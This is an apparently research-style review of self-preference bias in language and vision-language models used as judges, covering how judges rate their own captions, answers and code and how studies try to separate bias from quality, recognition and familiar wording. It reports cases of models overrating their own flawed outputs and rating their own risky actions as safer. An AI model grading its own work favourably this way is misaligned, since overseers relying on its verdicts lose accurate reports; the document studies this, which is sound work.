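Gemma-2-9B gave its own losing answers 43.5% of the vote and other models' losing answers 20.6%, so about half of its apparent self-preference remained. Qwen2.5-7B gave its own losing answers 30.0% and other models' 36.5%, so it showed no self-preference on that task.

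The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model with the DBG score of 41.7, confirm the suspicion about small models. When Roytburg and colleagues tested it on the same released answers, it gave 49.8% of the vote to its own losing answers and 50.0% to those of other models, about what random choice would produce.

The baseline also changed which models looked most biased. In programming, Qwen2.5-3B voted for its own losing answers more often than any other judge (50.1%), but its excess was −0.4 points. Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lower rates (25.8%) but the largest excess, 10.3 points. The larger Qwen models kept a clear excess on most tasks, so the earlier finding that some strong models favour themselves still holds under this test.

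The benefit of reasoning before the verdict became less certain. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's excess was higher with reasoning (18.9 points) than without it (9.4). On the knowledge questions, it was lower with reasoning (−4.8 points) than without it (10.3). The number of wrong answers also differed greatly between the two conditions (148 and 29 in mathematics), which makes them hard to compare directly.

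The stand-ins are imperfect matches because they and the judge's answer may have lost to the same rival by different margins. This could explain GPT-4's negative result on news summaries, since its stand-ins came from strong later models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better than GPT-4's own summaries. Overall, the match seems reasonable, since the judges' win rates correlated with those of their stand-ins at 0.85. Leaving out stand-ins from the judge's own family also made little difference.

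### What the 89.6% figure means

Roytburg and colleagues summarise their results with the figure 89.6% but describe it inconsistently. In the introduction, it is the average share of measured self-preference explained by the judges' uncertainty. In the abstract, 51% of examples remain statistically significant, and these cover 89.6% of the "total self-preference probability mass". In the conference's lay summary, true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

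The results, which cover 54 combinations of judge and dataset, support the introduction's version. The average fall from the original rate to the excess is 93.5%, or 89.6% without the four combinations on news summaries. No results table reports a probability mass. The lay summary's version can't be right, because 28 of the 54 combinations (52%) still show a statistically significant excess.

Even the introduction's version needs care, because a negative excess counts as a fall of more than 100%, which means the average is not strictly a share. The difference in percentage points is easier to interpret. Over the same 50 combinations, judges gave their own losing answers an average of 38.8% of the vote, only 4.8 points more than they gave other models' losing answers.

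The baseline shows that judges vote for other models' wrong answers nearly as often as for their own, but this doesn't establish that uncertainty explains the rest. The judges may be guessing, or they may share a mistaken belief with the models that wrote those answers. The original 38.8% also matters to anyone who relies on the judge, because a wrong answer that gets through does the same harm whatever the reason.

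### Newer models

The models in these experiments are mostly from 2024 or earlier. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, many of them from 2025, on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average grades were within 0.25 points. The researchers measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written the pair.

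Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

These figures probably include differences in taste and quality as well as self-preference. The two graders' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, about twice the margin for calling two answers equal. The baseline is weaker than Yang and colleagues suggest. Either answer in an outside pair can be the designated one, so the baseline is on average half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. It corrects for inconsistent verdicts, but it doesn't correct for other biases, such as when a judge favors long answers and its own answers are long.

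The story-selection experiment avoided differences in writing style by having the models choose from ready-made sentences. A statistical model then adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. The ten judges scored their own selections 0.18 points too high on average. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, each gave one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time. Without those two, the average bias was 0.003 points. Lin's argument could explain the difference, since a judge that scores everything alike will overrate any poor work, including its own.

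Individual judges can be biased even when the average bias is near zero. When the researchers let the bias vary from judge to judge, they found no significant average bias across the ten judges but large differences between them. This is compatible with the mix of positive and negative biases that Yang and colleagues found.

### Applying the tests to the chart captions

The chart study had some of these controls. GPT-4V graded both correctors' captions without being told which corrector had written each one, and the small human check served as a rough gold judgment.

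The study did not have a human label for every corrected caption. With those labels, the formula from Roytburg and colleagues would apply directly to yes-or-no grading. Acc would be the share of GPT-4V's corrected captions that are truly factual, ILSP the share of its false captions that it passes, and LSP the share of its factual captions that it passes. The bias would be GPT-4V's overall pass rate for its corrected captions minus Acc.

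The study also had no baseline of equally false captions by another author. Suppose GPT-4V passed 45% of its own corrected captions that were still false. If it also passed 42% of another system's false captions, it would be a poor judge of charts but show little bias towards itself. If it passed only 20% of them, the case for self-enhancement bias would be much stronger. The published pass rates don't show which is true, because they combine factual and false captions.

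A corrector from an unrelated model family would be better for this comparison than C2TFEC, which relied on GPT-4. The false captions would also have to be about equally bad, since one wrong value is easier to miss than five.

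## Twelve vision-language models grading one another's captions

The chart study compared only a few judges. In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested more for their benchmark *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. They took 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 existing datasets and collected about 17,000 responses from six vision-language models. Models then judged the responses by scoring one from 1 to 5, picking the better of two, or ranking several. Six of the researchers did the same tasks by hand.

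GPT-4V slightly favoured its own responses, while Gemini's scores had much the same distribution whichever model had written the response. The researchers took this as a sign that Gemini was the fairer judge, but it may only have been worse at telling responses apart, which would make it look even-handed whether or not it was. Gemini gave most responses about a 4, and its scores were inconsistent. When each judge scored the same response six times, GPT-4V gave the same score more than half the time for 61% of responses, compared with only 5% for Gemini.

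GPT-4V's preference is also hard to interpret. The researchers noticed that it gave higher marks to responses that protect people's privacy, in line with its training. Its own responses probably score higher for this reason, but so would any other model's responses that protected privacy as well.

### The captions and the judges

Koyama and colleagues designed their 2026 study to separate preference from quality. They used the 4,500 photographs in the validation set of nocaps, a standard captioning dataset, and asked 12 models for a one-sentence caption of each. All 12 models then graded all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written reference captions in the prompt and once without. The researchers released the resulting 1,296,000 scores and the captions as a dataset called SelfEval-Cap.

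The models ranged from small open ones with about 4 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge saw the photograph and one caption, but not the name of the model that wrote it. It had to give its reasons first and then a score from 0 to 100, which was rescaled to between 0 and 1. The researchers expected self-preference because a model's own captions consist of words to which it assigns high probability, and earlier work on text had found that judges overrate such wording.

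### How the philautia score works

The researchers call their measure the philautia score, after the Greek word for self-love. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Average the scores that each judge gave to each generator's captions, and put the averages in a table with a row for every generator and a column for every judge.
2. Standardise each column: subtract the judge's average and divide by its standard deviation (a measure of how widely its scores vary). This removes differences in strictness and in how much of the scale a judge uses. DeepSeek-VL2's average score was 0.819, for example, and Molmo's was 0.490.
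3. Standardise each row in the same way. This removes differences in quality between generators, as the judges see them.
4. Read the diagonal, where the generator and the judge are the same model. A positive number means that the model rated its own captions higher than the judges did on average, after both adjustments.

Here is an invented example with three models. Each cell contains the raw score out of 100, followed by the values after steps 2 and 3.

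| Generator | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 → 1.22 → **0.71** | 90 → 0 → −1.41 | 50 → 1.22 → 0.71 |
| B | 70 → 0 → 0 | 95 → 1.22 → **1.22** | 40 → −1.22 → −1.22 |
| C | 60 → −1.22 → −0.71 | 85 → −1.22 → −0.71 | 45 → 0 → **1.41** |

Model C has the highest philautia score, although it gave its own captions only 45, less than either of the other judges gave them. C is a strict judge, so 45 is average among the scores it gives, while the other two judges both gave C's captions their lowest scores.

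Model A has a positive score even though judge C placed A's captions as high as A did, because judge B placed its own captions above A's. One judge's self-preference can therefore make another model look biased. This effect is much smaller with twelve models, because when a judge raises its own score, its average rises by only a twelfth of the increase.

### All twelve scores were positive

Every model had a positive philautia score in both settings. The table combines the paper's scores with the reference-free scores from Koyama and colleagues' project page.

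| Model | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |
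| Phi-3.5-Vision | above 0 | 1.26 |

If no judge favoured itself, each diagonal score would be about as likely to be negative as positive, and all twelve would be positive roughly once in 4,000 tries. The result is strong evidence that self-preference is common among these models, but weaker evidence that each of the twelve has it, since some scores are low and depend on how the other judges behaved.

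For the eleven models with both figures, the average self-preference score was higher with references (1.75) than without them (1.48), although one might expect references to reduce it by giving the judge something to check its own reading of the picture against. Six models scored higher with references, four scored lower, and InternVL2.5 hardly changed.

Koyama and colleagues conclude that references affect the bias and need careful design. The increases could instead come from step 3, which divides by the amount of disagreement among the judges. If references made the judges agree more closely about a model's captions, the same favouritism in raw points would produce a higher philautia score.

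The researchers also give examples of individual captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a picture of some wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not there. Most judges gave this caption a lower score than usual. Gemini gave it 1.000, the highest possible score and 0.239 above its average for its own captions. DeepSeek-VL2 gave 0.940 to its own caption calling a bow a blowgun, and LLaVA-1.5 gave 0.932 to its own caption calling rice crispy balls marshmallows.

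These three cases show that the undeserved credit can go to plain factual errors as well as to matters of style. The researchers picked them as illustrations, so they don't show how often such errors get high marks. In all three, the judge may simply have misread the picture the same way it did when it wrote the caption.

### Favouring related models

The off-diagonal entries show how each judge treated the other eleven models. Four of the twelve models, Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision, generate text with a version of the Qwen language model. When these four judged one another, 9 of the 12 entries were positive. Among all 495 possible groups of four models, the Qwen-based group had the second-highest number of positive entries.

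When grading without references, LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors' captions about as much as its own. Its standardised scores were 1.40 for LLaVA-NeXT's captions, 1.30 for LLaVA-OneVision's and 1.26 for its own. LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's projector and some of its training data. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions generated by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model.

This pattern fits the family bias researchers had measured in text judges, but the cause is less certain here. In the text experiments on preference leakage, researchers controlled which model supplied the training data, while Koyama and colleagues compared finished models that differ in many ways at once. LLaVA-OneVision belongs to both the LLaVA and Qwen families, since it combines LLaVA training data with a Qwen language model.

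Some strong preferences also occurred between models with no known family connection. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other. With references, InternVL2.5 favoured LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5, though it shares neither a vision encoder nor a language model with them. The companies behind the proprietary models don't disclose their training data, so GPT-4o may have a hidden connection to DeepSeek-VL2.

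### What the philautia score leaves out

Koyama and colleagues had no human ratings of the 54,000 captions, so a philautia score measures a judge's disagreement with eleven other models, and the judge could be right. For example, a model that is better than the rest at reading small signs in photographs might mention the signs in its captions and rate those captions as accurate, while the other judges mark them down. Its philautia score would be high even though its verdicts were correct.

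How well a judge agrees with people about captions it didn't write doesn't show how much it favors its own. On Flickr8k-Expert, a set of human ratings from 2013, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 agreed with people equally well (a Kendall's tau of 0.546 for both), but their reference-free philautia scores were 1.12 and 3.03, respectively.

The score also cannot exceed the square root of 11, or about 3.32, because the twelve standardised values in each row add up to 0 and their squares add up to 12. InternVL2.5's score of 3.02 is close to this limit. Its square is 9.1, so the grade InternVL2.5 gave its own captions accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the grades those captions received.

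Because the total is fixed, one extreme score limits the other scores in the row. LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL's captions a score of −3.25, the lowest in the whole table. With that entry in the row, no other judge's score could exceed about 0.95, including Qwen2.5-VL's own. Qwen2.5-VL's philautia score of 0.49 looks like the lowest of all, but removing LLaVA-1.5 from the calculation raised it to 0.934. GPT-4o's low score also needs some care, because it was second lowest with references but higher than both Molmo's and Eagle2's without them.

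For anyone who wants to use these models as judges, the main missing information is the size of the bias in ordinary points. If eleven judges agreed exactly after step 2 and the twelfth rated its own captions higher, its philautia score would be 3.32 however small or large the difference. So Gemini's score of 2.64 and GPT-4o's 0.55 do not mean that Gemini's bias is five times as large.

The study also doesn't test the situation that raised the question for charts. Each model wrote its own one-sentence captions for photographs, and none corrected another's text. The judges had to assess how well a caption covered the important content and penalise redundant or excess information. A judge following these instructions could give a high score to a caption with one false detail, whereas the chart study's yes-or-no question required the judge to fail such a caption. The philautia scores make it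 more plausible that GPT-4V favoured its own corrections, but they can't show by how much, or whether a model judges a caption it has only corrected as it would one it wrote entirely itself.

### Answers about images, measured in points

*Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing raw figures, though it is mainly about whether models can still answer questions about a picture that arrives in separate pieces. Eleven open models, some released in 2026, answered 300 questions under 16 conditions, three times each. All eleven then graded every answer as right or wrong against a reference answer, which gave 1.74 million verdicts.

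For each pair of models, the researchers calculated

residual = score − generator's average − judge's average + overall average

This subtracts out quality and strictness and keeps the result in percentage points. In the invented example above, it gives 5 points for each of the three models, although their philautia scores were 0.71, 1.22 and 1.41.

All eleven models had a positive residual for their own answers, averaging 2.6 points. Ministral-3-8B had the smallest, 0.5 points, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B the largest, 12.9. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the average is about 1.6 points. The judges' strictness varied much more: the most lenient judge passed 72.0% of all answers and the strictest 40.4%. So for most of these models, the choice of judge affects a score far more than whether the judge is grading itself.

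The 12.9 points may reflect an inability to recognise bad work rather than favouritism, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B was the weakest model in the study. Lin's work on text showed that a judge that can't recognise bad work will overrate it whoever wrote it, and subtracting averages doesn't remove this effect. If a judge passed every model's answers at the same rate, its residual for the weakest model would equal the gap between that model's score and the average. That gap could easily exceed ten points here, since the models' average scores ranged from 33.4% to 62.9%. The philautia score handles this better because step 2 also adjusts for how widely a judge's scores vary.

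The residual may also err in the other direction. Eight of the eleven models belong to the Qwen series. If they favour one another, they raise the average score for each Qwen model's answers, so the residual understates how much each one favours itself.

Teja and colleagues did compare the judges with people, using two annotators who checked 400 conversations. The majority vote of the eleven judges matched the human verdict in 96.0% of them, while the best single judge matched it in 92.5%. The other judges are therefore a more trustworthy standard here than in the caption study, although having a reference answer also makes the grading much easier.

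Recent text-only studies disagree about whether the bias remains after such adjustments. *DistressBench* (2026) used the same subtraction on three judges that scored 25 models' replies to people in crisis. Llama 4 Maverick seemed to favour its own family, but it was lenient with all the models, and its residual after the adjustment was slightly negative (−0.009). The other two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had residuals of 0.012 and −0.004, while the largest residual for an unrelated model was 0.058. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found a bias in every judge's rankings, but the result depended on the measure, since Qwen 3.8 27B had a clear bias when it ranked answers (+0.32) and none when it scored them (0.00).

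### Diagrams and generated pictures

In *EduIllustrate*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on illustrated explanations of school problems. The models wrote the text and the code that drew the diagrams. To check their main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro, for self-preference, the researchers also had GPT-5 grade the explanations for 20 of the problems.

| Generator | Score from GPT-5 (%) | Score from Gemini (%) | GPT-5 minus Gemini (points) |
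|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 61.2 | +20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8 | 63.4 | +9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 74.6 | 67.8 | +7.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.8 | 81.2 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 79.6 | 88.8 | −9.2 |

GPT-5 ranked itself first of the five models, and Gemini ranked GPT-5 last. Bi and colleagues conclude that Gemini's self-preference, at 9.2 points, is less than half of GPT-5's, at 20.6. But these figures partly reflect how strictly each judge scores. GPT-5 gave the other three models scores that were 4.7 points higher on average than Gemini's. Adjusting for that difference lowers GPT-5's self-preference to 15.9 points and raises Gemini's to 13.9, so the two are nearly equal.

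GPT-5 also used a much narrower range of scores. After adjusting for this as well, using a straight line fitted to the three outside models, the excess is about 10 points for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Three models are too few for a precise correction. With only two judges, it is also impossible to tell whether GPT-5 overrated its own work or Gemini underrated it.

When the output is a picture, the judge and the generator are usually different models from the same company, so any favouritism would be family bias. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used AI image editors to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs taken from cars. Three judges decided whether each result looked real and kept the rest of the scene intact. GPT-4o accepted images from OpenAI's editor about as often as the three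 judges did on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted images from Google's editor less often than the average. For rain, it accepted 65%, compared with an average of 87%.

Gemini was strict with every editor, not just Google's, though Ruck and colleagues describe it as self-critical. Its acceptance rate was lower than that of the other two judges by 24 points for Google's images, 35 for OpenAI's, 37 for Flux's and 15 for Alibaba's. By this measure, Gemini was milder with Google's images than with most others. The other two judges accepted nearly all the images from the three best editors, which leaves little room to detect a preference in either direction.

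The same problem affects *IGenBench* (2026), a test of generated infographics. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored Google's two image generators lower than judges from OpenAI and Zhipu AI did, and concludes that Gemini doesn't favour them. However, Gemini also gave lower scores than both judges to generators from other companies, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 (0.47, against 0.52 and 0.57).

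## Recognising its own text or finding it familiar

In most of these studies the judge was not told who had written an output, so any preference for its own must have come from something in the output itself. Two possible explanations concern the wording. The judge may recognise its own text and prefer it for that reason, or it may prefer any familiar text, which will usually favour its own most. Researchers have tested both explanations on text alone, without images. A prompt can also reveal the author, which has separate effects.

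### Self-recognition in news summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model pairs of summaries of the same article, one its own and the other by a different model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked which summary the model had written and which was better. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the summaries, and averaged the model's confidence.

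GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the other two models. It also reversed its answer 89% of the time when the order of the summaries changed, compared with 25% for GPT-4, so few of its preferences were stable.

Researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries to see whether recognition affects preference. After training on examples from 500 articles, both models were more than 90% accurate. Self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition, even when a model was trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

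Any training might have changed both measures, so the researchers also trained copies of the models on unrelated tasks. Some learned to choose whichever summary was longer, had more vowels or was more readable. Others learned to answer "1" every time or at random. All the copies fell on the same line, which the researchers take as evidence that no simple side effect of training explains the link. But the model answers both prompts with a "1" or a "2" about the same two summaries. Training that changes how it chooses between summaries could therefore shift both answers together, whether or not it recognises its own text.

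The link could also run the other way, if a model identifies whichever summary it rates higher as its own. The researchers checked whether training had improved the summaries and found that judges, on average, slightly preferred the ones from before training. This doesn't rule out that models guess authorship from quality. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, with different prompts, in which models asked to find their own answer picked the one they judged best.

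In a more direct test, the researchers told each model who had written the two summaries, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with the labels swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own even when the label was false. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either dataset.

So authorship labels can change a model's preference, at least on one dataset, but the experiment does not show that a model works out authorship itself when there is no label. Panickssery and colleagues say their evidence supports a causal link without fully establishing it. They had no human ratings to measure how much of the preference was undeserved, and Roytburg and colleagues later found no excess self-preference in GPT-4 on the CNN/DailyMail summaries.

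### Newer models often fail the recognition test

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then read all the texts, one at a time, and answered whether it had written each one.

When asked whether they had written a text, the ten models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. A model that always answered no would have been right 90% of the time, because a tenth of the texts were its own. When asked to pick the author from a list of all ten models, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about what guessing would give. On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those models had written 40% of the texts.

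These results may understate how well the models can recognise their own text. GPT-5 almost never claimed a text, and in one explanation it said that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. A single text is also harder to identify than one of a pair, and GPT-4's recognition had similarly dropped when Panickssery and colleagues showed it one summary at a time. But a judge that scores captions one by one faces the same difficulty, so it is unlikely to become biased by explicitly identifying captions as its own.

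### Perplexity

The familiarity explanation doesn't require a judge to know who wrote anything. It relies on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If a text has N tokens and the model gives the i-th token a probability pᵢ, based on everything before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model's own text tends to have low perplexity because the model builds it largely from words to which it gives high probabilities. Suppose a model gives the three words of "a grey cushion" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words at each step. If it gives the words of "a slate bolster" probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.01, the perplexity is about 21.5. Both phrases could describe the same object, but the first is much more familiar to the model.

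Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' verdicts with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then calculated how often the judge and the human voters preferred the first answer in each group. Four of the six judges they analysed this way clearly favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, and so did the Llama models they added later.

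The researchers then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that didn't. For four of the six judges, win rates in the two groups were similar at the same difference in perplexity. These judges overrated familiar answers regardless of their source, so the researchers concluded that self-preference is a preference for low perplexity.

However, the study has a large gap, because its analysis of what causes the bias omits GPT-4, whose perplexities the researchers could not obtain. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges in the main experiment. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The researchers used the difference, 0.520, as their measure of bias.

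One of the judges they analysed, the open model oasst-pythia-12b, also fits the theory poorly. It favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, and its own answers had lower perplexity on average than other models', so it should have favoured itself. Yet its bias score was slightly negative. Nine of the 20 models tested by Yang and colleagues favoured other models' answers, which raises the same difficulty. Familiarity may push a judge towards its own text, but other preferences can evidently outweigh it.

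*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. That correlation accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. Even at equal differences in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese.

### Why familiarity would also favour relatives

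Familiarity could also explain family bias. Related models are likely to give high probabilities to one another's wording, so a judge should favour text from related models too, though usually less than its own.

*Who Judges Matters* describes a test without self-grading. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from all four. Each family's answers did 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points better with the judge from their own family than with the other three judges. Answers from the judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 for answers from other families (a perplexity of about 4).

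When the researchers added this difference in predictability to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because something else could make an answer both more predictable to a judge and more appealing to it. The researchers also measured predictability from only the first 400 characters of each answer. To isolate the cause, they suggest varying an answer's predictability while keeping its quality fixed.

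### Testing both explanations on the same outputs

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested both recognition and familiarity. Their judges decided whether an output met individual requirements, such as whether a program would pass a particular test. Two of the three benchmarks had answers a computer could check. The researchers divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

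One analysis of nine open models compared outputs with similar perplexity, which is lower when a text is more familiar to the judge. If familiarity explained all of the bias, the bias ratio should have fallen to about 1. In the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, it was 1.48 for programming, 1.03 for medical advice and 0.94 for following instructions. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the bias in programming, although a judge's own programs could still have been the most familiar ones within that quarter.

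The researchers also asked each judge whether it had written each output. In programming, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own outputs that it claimed and 0.72 for those it didn't. For instructions, the difference was small (1.16 and 1.09). The programming result could reflect self-recognition, but the judge may also simply claim whatever looks correct. It would then pass more of the faulty programs it claimed because it had missed their errors, even if authorship had no influence on the grade.

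The results for related models are harder to explain by self-recognition. In programming, GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a ratio of 5.97 for its own failures and 8.95 for GPT-5's, so it was more lenient with GPT-5 than with itself. This is probably partly because stronger models' mistakes are harder for judges to catch, as Pombal and colleagues found.

### Evidence from inside the models

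Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found that this chat model could distinguish its own text from human text when it saw both. The base model, which had no chat training, could barely do so. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), the same line of work isolated a pattern of activations associated with self-recognition, and strengthening or weakening this pattern could make the model claim or deny having written a text.

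*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) built a similar pattern from the difference between biased and unbiased verdicts, and used it to shift a judge's preferences on XSUM summaries. Changing the activations can therefore change self-preference, but because the researchers derived the pattern from the verdicts themselves, the result doesn't show that the judge's preference came from recognition.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for recognition that a model does not report. They measured entropy, or how spread out a model's probabilities are for the next token. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had the lowest entropy when it read its own.

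The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion. In one model with checkpoints from every stage of training, it first appeared when the model learned to answer as an assistant. The researchers traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. Altering this signal changed the entropy.

A model can therefore process its own text differently without being able to name the author, which may be why models fail the explicit tests. G. and Lindsey also found that explicit answers about authorship depend on a different internal mechanism. Their surprise signal is close to what perplexity measures, so familiarity may be one way a model registers its own text, in which case the recognition and familiarity explanations overlap. The study did not measure grades, so it doesn't show whether lower entropy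 leads to higher grades.

### When the judge learns that it is the author

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tested labels on the story selections described earlier. The researchers matched selections that a judge had scored about equally without labels. They then showed the judge each selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of another language model. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on the 7-point scale, and the increase appeared in all ten judges. The selection's actual source had no significant effect.

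Six of the judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, and lower scores to the others, than they had given without labels. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

A conversation can also show which outputs are the model's own, even without a label. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a 2025 study, covered ten models and 4,500 samples, including ethical dilemmas, factual questions and computer tasks. After the researchers forced a model to click a phishing link, it rated the click as 20% less risky than when it judged the same action in isolation. The researchers call this self-attribution bias.

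In a fuller version of the work, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared three ways of asking a model to grade its own computer code:

- In the same turn, the model writes the code and grades it in one response.
- In a later turn, the code appears in the conversation as the model's earlier response, and the user then asks for a grade.
- In a fresh conversation, the user supplies the code and asks for a grade.

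In a fresh conversation, a judge scored working code above faulty code in 99% of comparisons. The figure fell to 92% in a later turn and 89% in the same turn, mainly because scores for faulty code rose. When one model graded another's code in these formats, it stayed at 99%, so the conversation format alone was not enough to produce the effect in this test. The model generally had to be grading code it had actually written, which suggests that some form of recognition contributes.

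Stating the author in words made little difference, with average ratings usually staying within half a point of one another on a 10-point scale. This result is closer to that of the label experiment than it seems, because a shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, compared with up to 5% for half a point out of 10. Judging story ideas also depends more on taste than judging the security of code does.

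These results matter for anyone who asks a chatbot to check a caption it has just written, but the experiments on code don't show how large the effect would be for captions in an ongoing chat. Self-attribution from the conversation can't explain why GPT-4V passed more of its own corrections in the chart-caption study, because it judged each caption in a separate prompt.

### Where the explanations disagree

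The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause of the bias.

| Change | Recognition of its own text | Familiar wording | Authorship given in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase disguises the judge's output | Preference falls | Preference falls if the new wording is less predictable to the judge | No change if the prompt stays the same |
| The judge rewrites the rival's output in its own words | Preference falls, since both now look like its own | Preference falls, since both are now familiar | No change if the prompt stays the same |
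| Someone swaps the authors' labels | Preference follows the label if the judge trusts it over the text | No change | Preference reverses |
| A sibling model is the author | No favour, unless the judge mistakes the text for its own | Some favour | No favour, unless the prompt names the family |

None of the three explanations fits all the results. Swapping labels sometimes changes verdicts, which familiarity can't explain, and it is difficult to explain why models favour sibling models by self-recognition alone.

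In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing some words with synonyms reduced self-preference, as both wording explanations predict. Surprisingly, when the judge paraphrased the competing model's answer so that both answers would be in its own style, self-recognition and harmful self-preference increased. The researchers suggest that once style no longer separates the answers, the judge prefers the one whose content it agrees with, and paraphrasing leaves that content unchanged.

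Agreement on content may also matter more than style for the chart corrections, because GPT-4V and C2TFEC probably differed more in how they read the charts than in how they worded their corrections.

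## Misreading the image the same way twice

A judge that misreads an image the same way twice can overrate its own captions even if it doesn't prefer its own wording. GPT-4V may have done this with the charts. In the dog example, a model that mistakes the grey cushion for a cat will write "a grey cat" in its caption. When it grades the caption, it uses the same vision encoder and will probably make the same mistake again, so it would pass the caption no matter who wrote it.

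Text judges have a similar problem, since a model that gets a sum wrong may get it wrong again when checking it. But with images, the error can arise before the model processes any of the caption.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose 100 captions contain one error each, and a model detects 40% of them. It corrects those 40 errors and leaves the other 60. The same model then judges all 100 captions. If it misses exactly what it missed before, it finds none of the remaining 60 errors. A judge with the same detection rate, but whose misses are independent of the first model's, would find 40% of them, or 24.

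Now suppose a rival that is just as good, but misses different errors, also corrects the original captions. The first model judges both sets.

| Who corrected the captions | Truly factual | Rejected by the judge | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| The equally good rival | 40 | 24 | 76 |

The judge passes 24 more of its own corrections than of the other set, although the two sets are equally accurate and it has no preference for its own work. Favouritism therefore isn't needed to explain a gap as large as the 25 points between the grades GPT-4V gave its own chart corrections and those it gave C2TFEC's.

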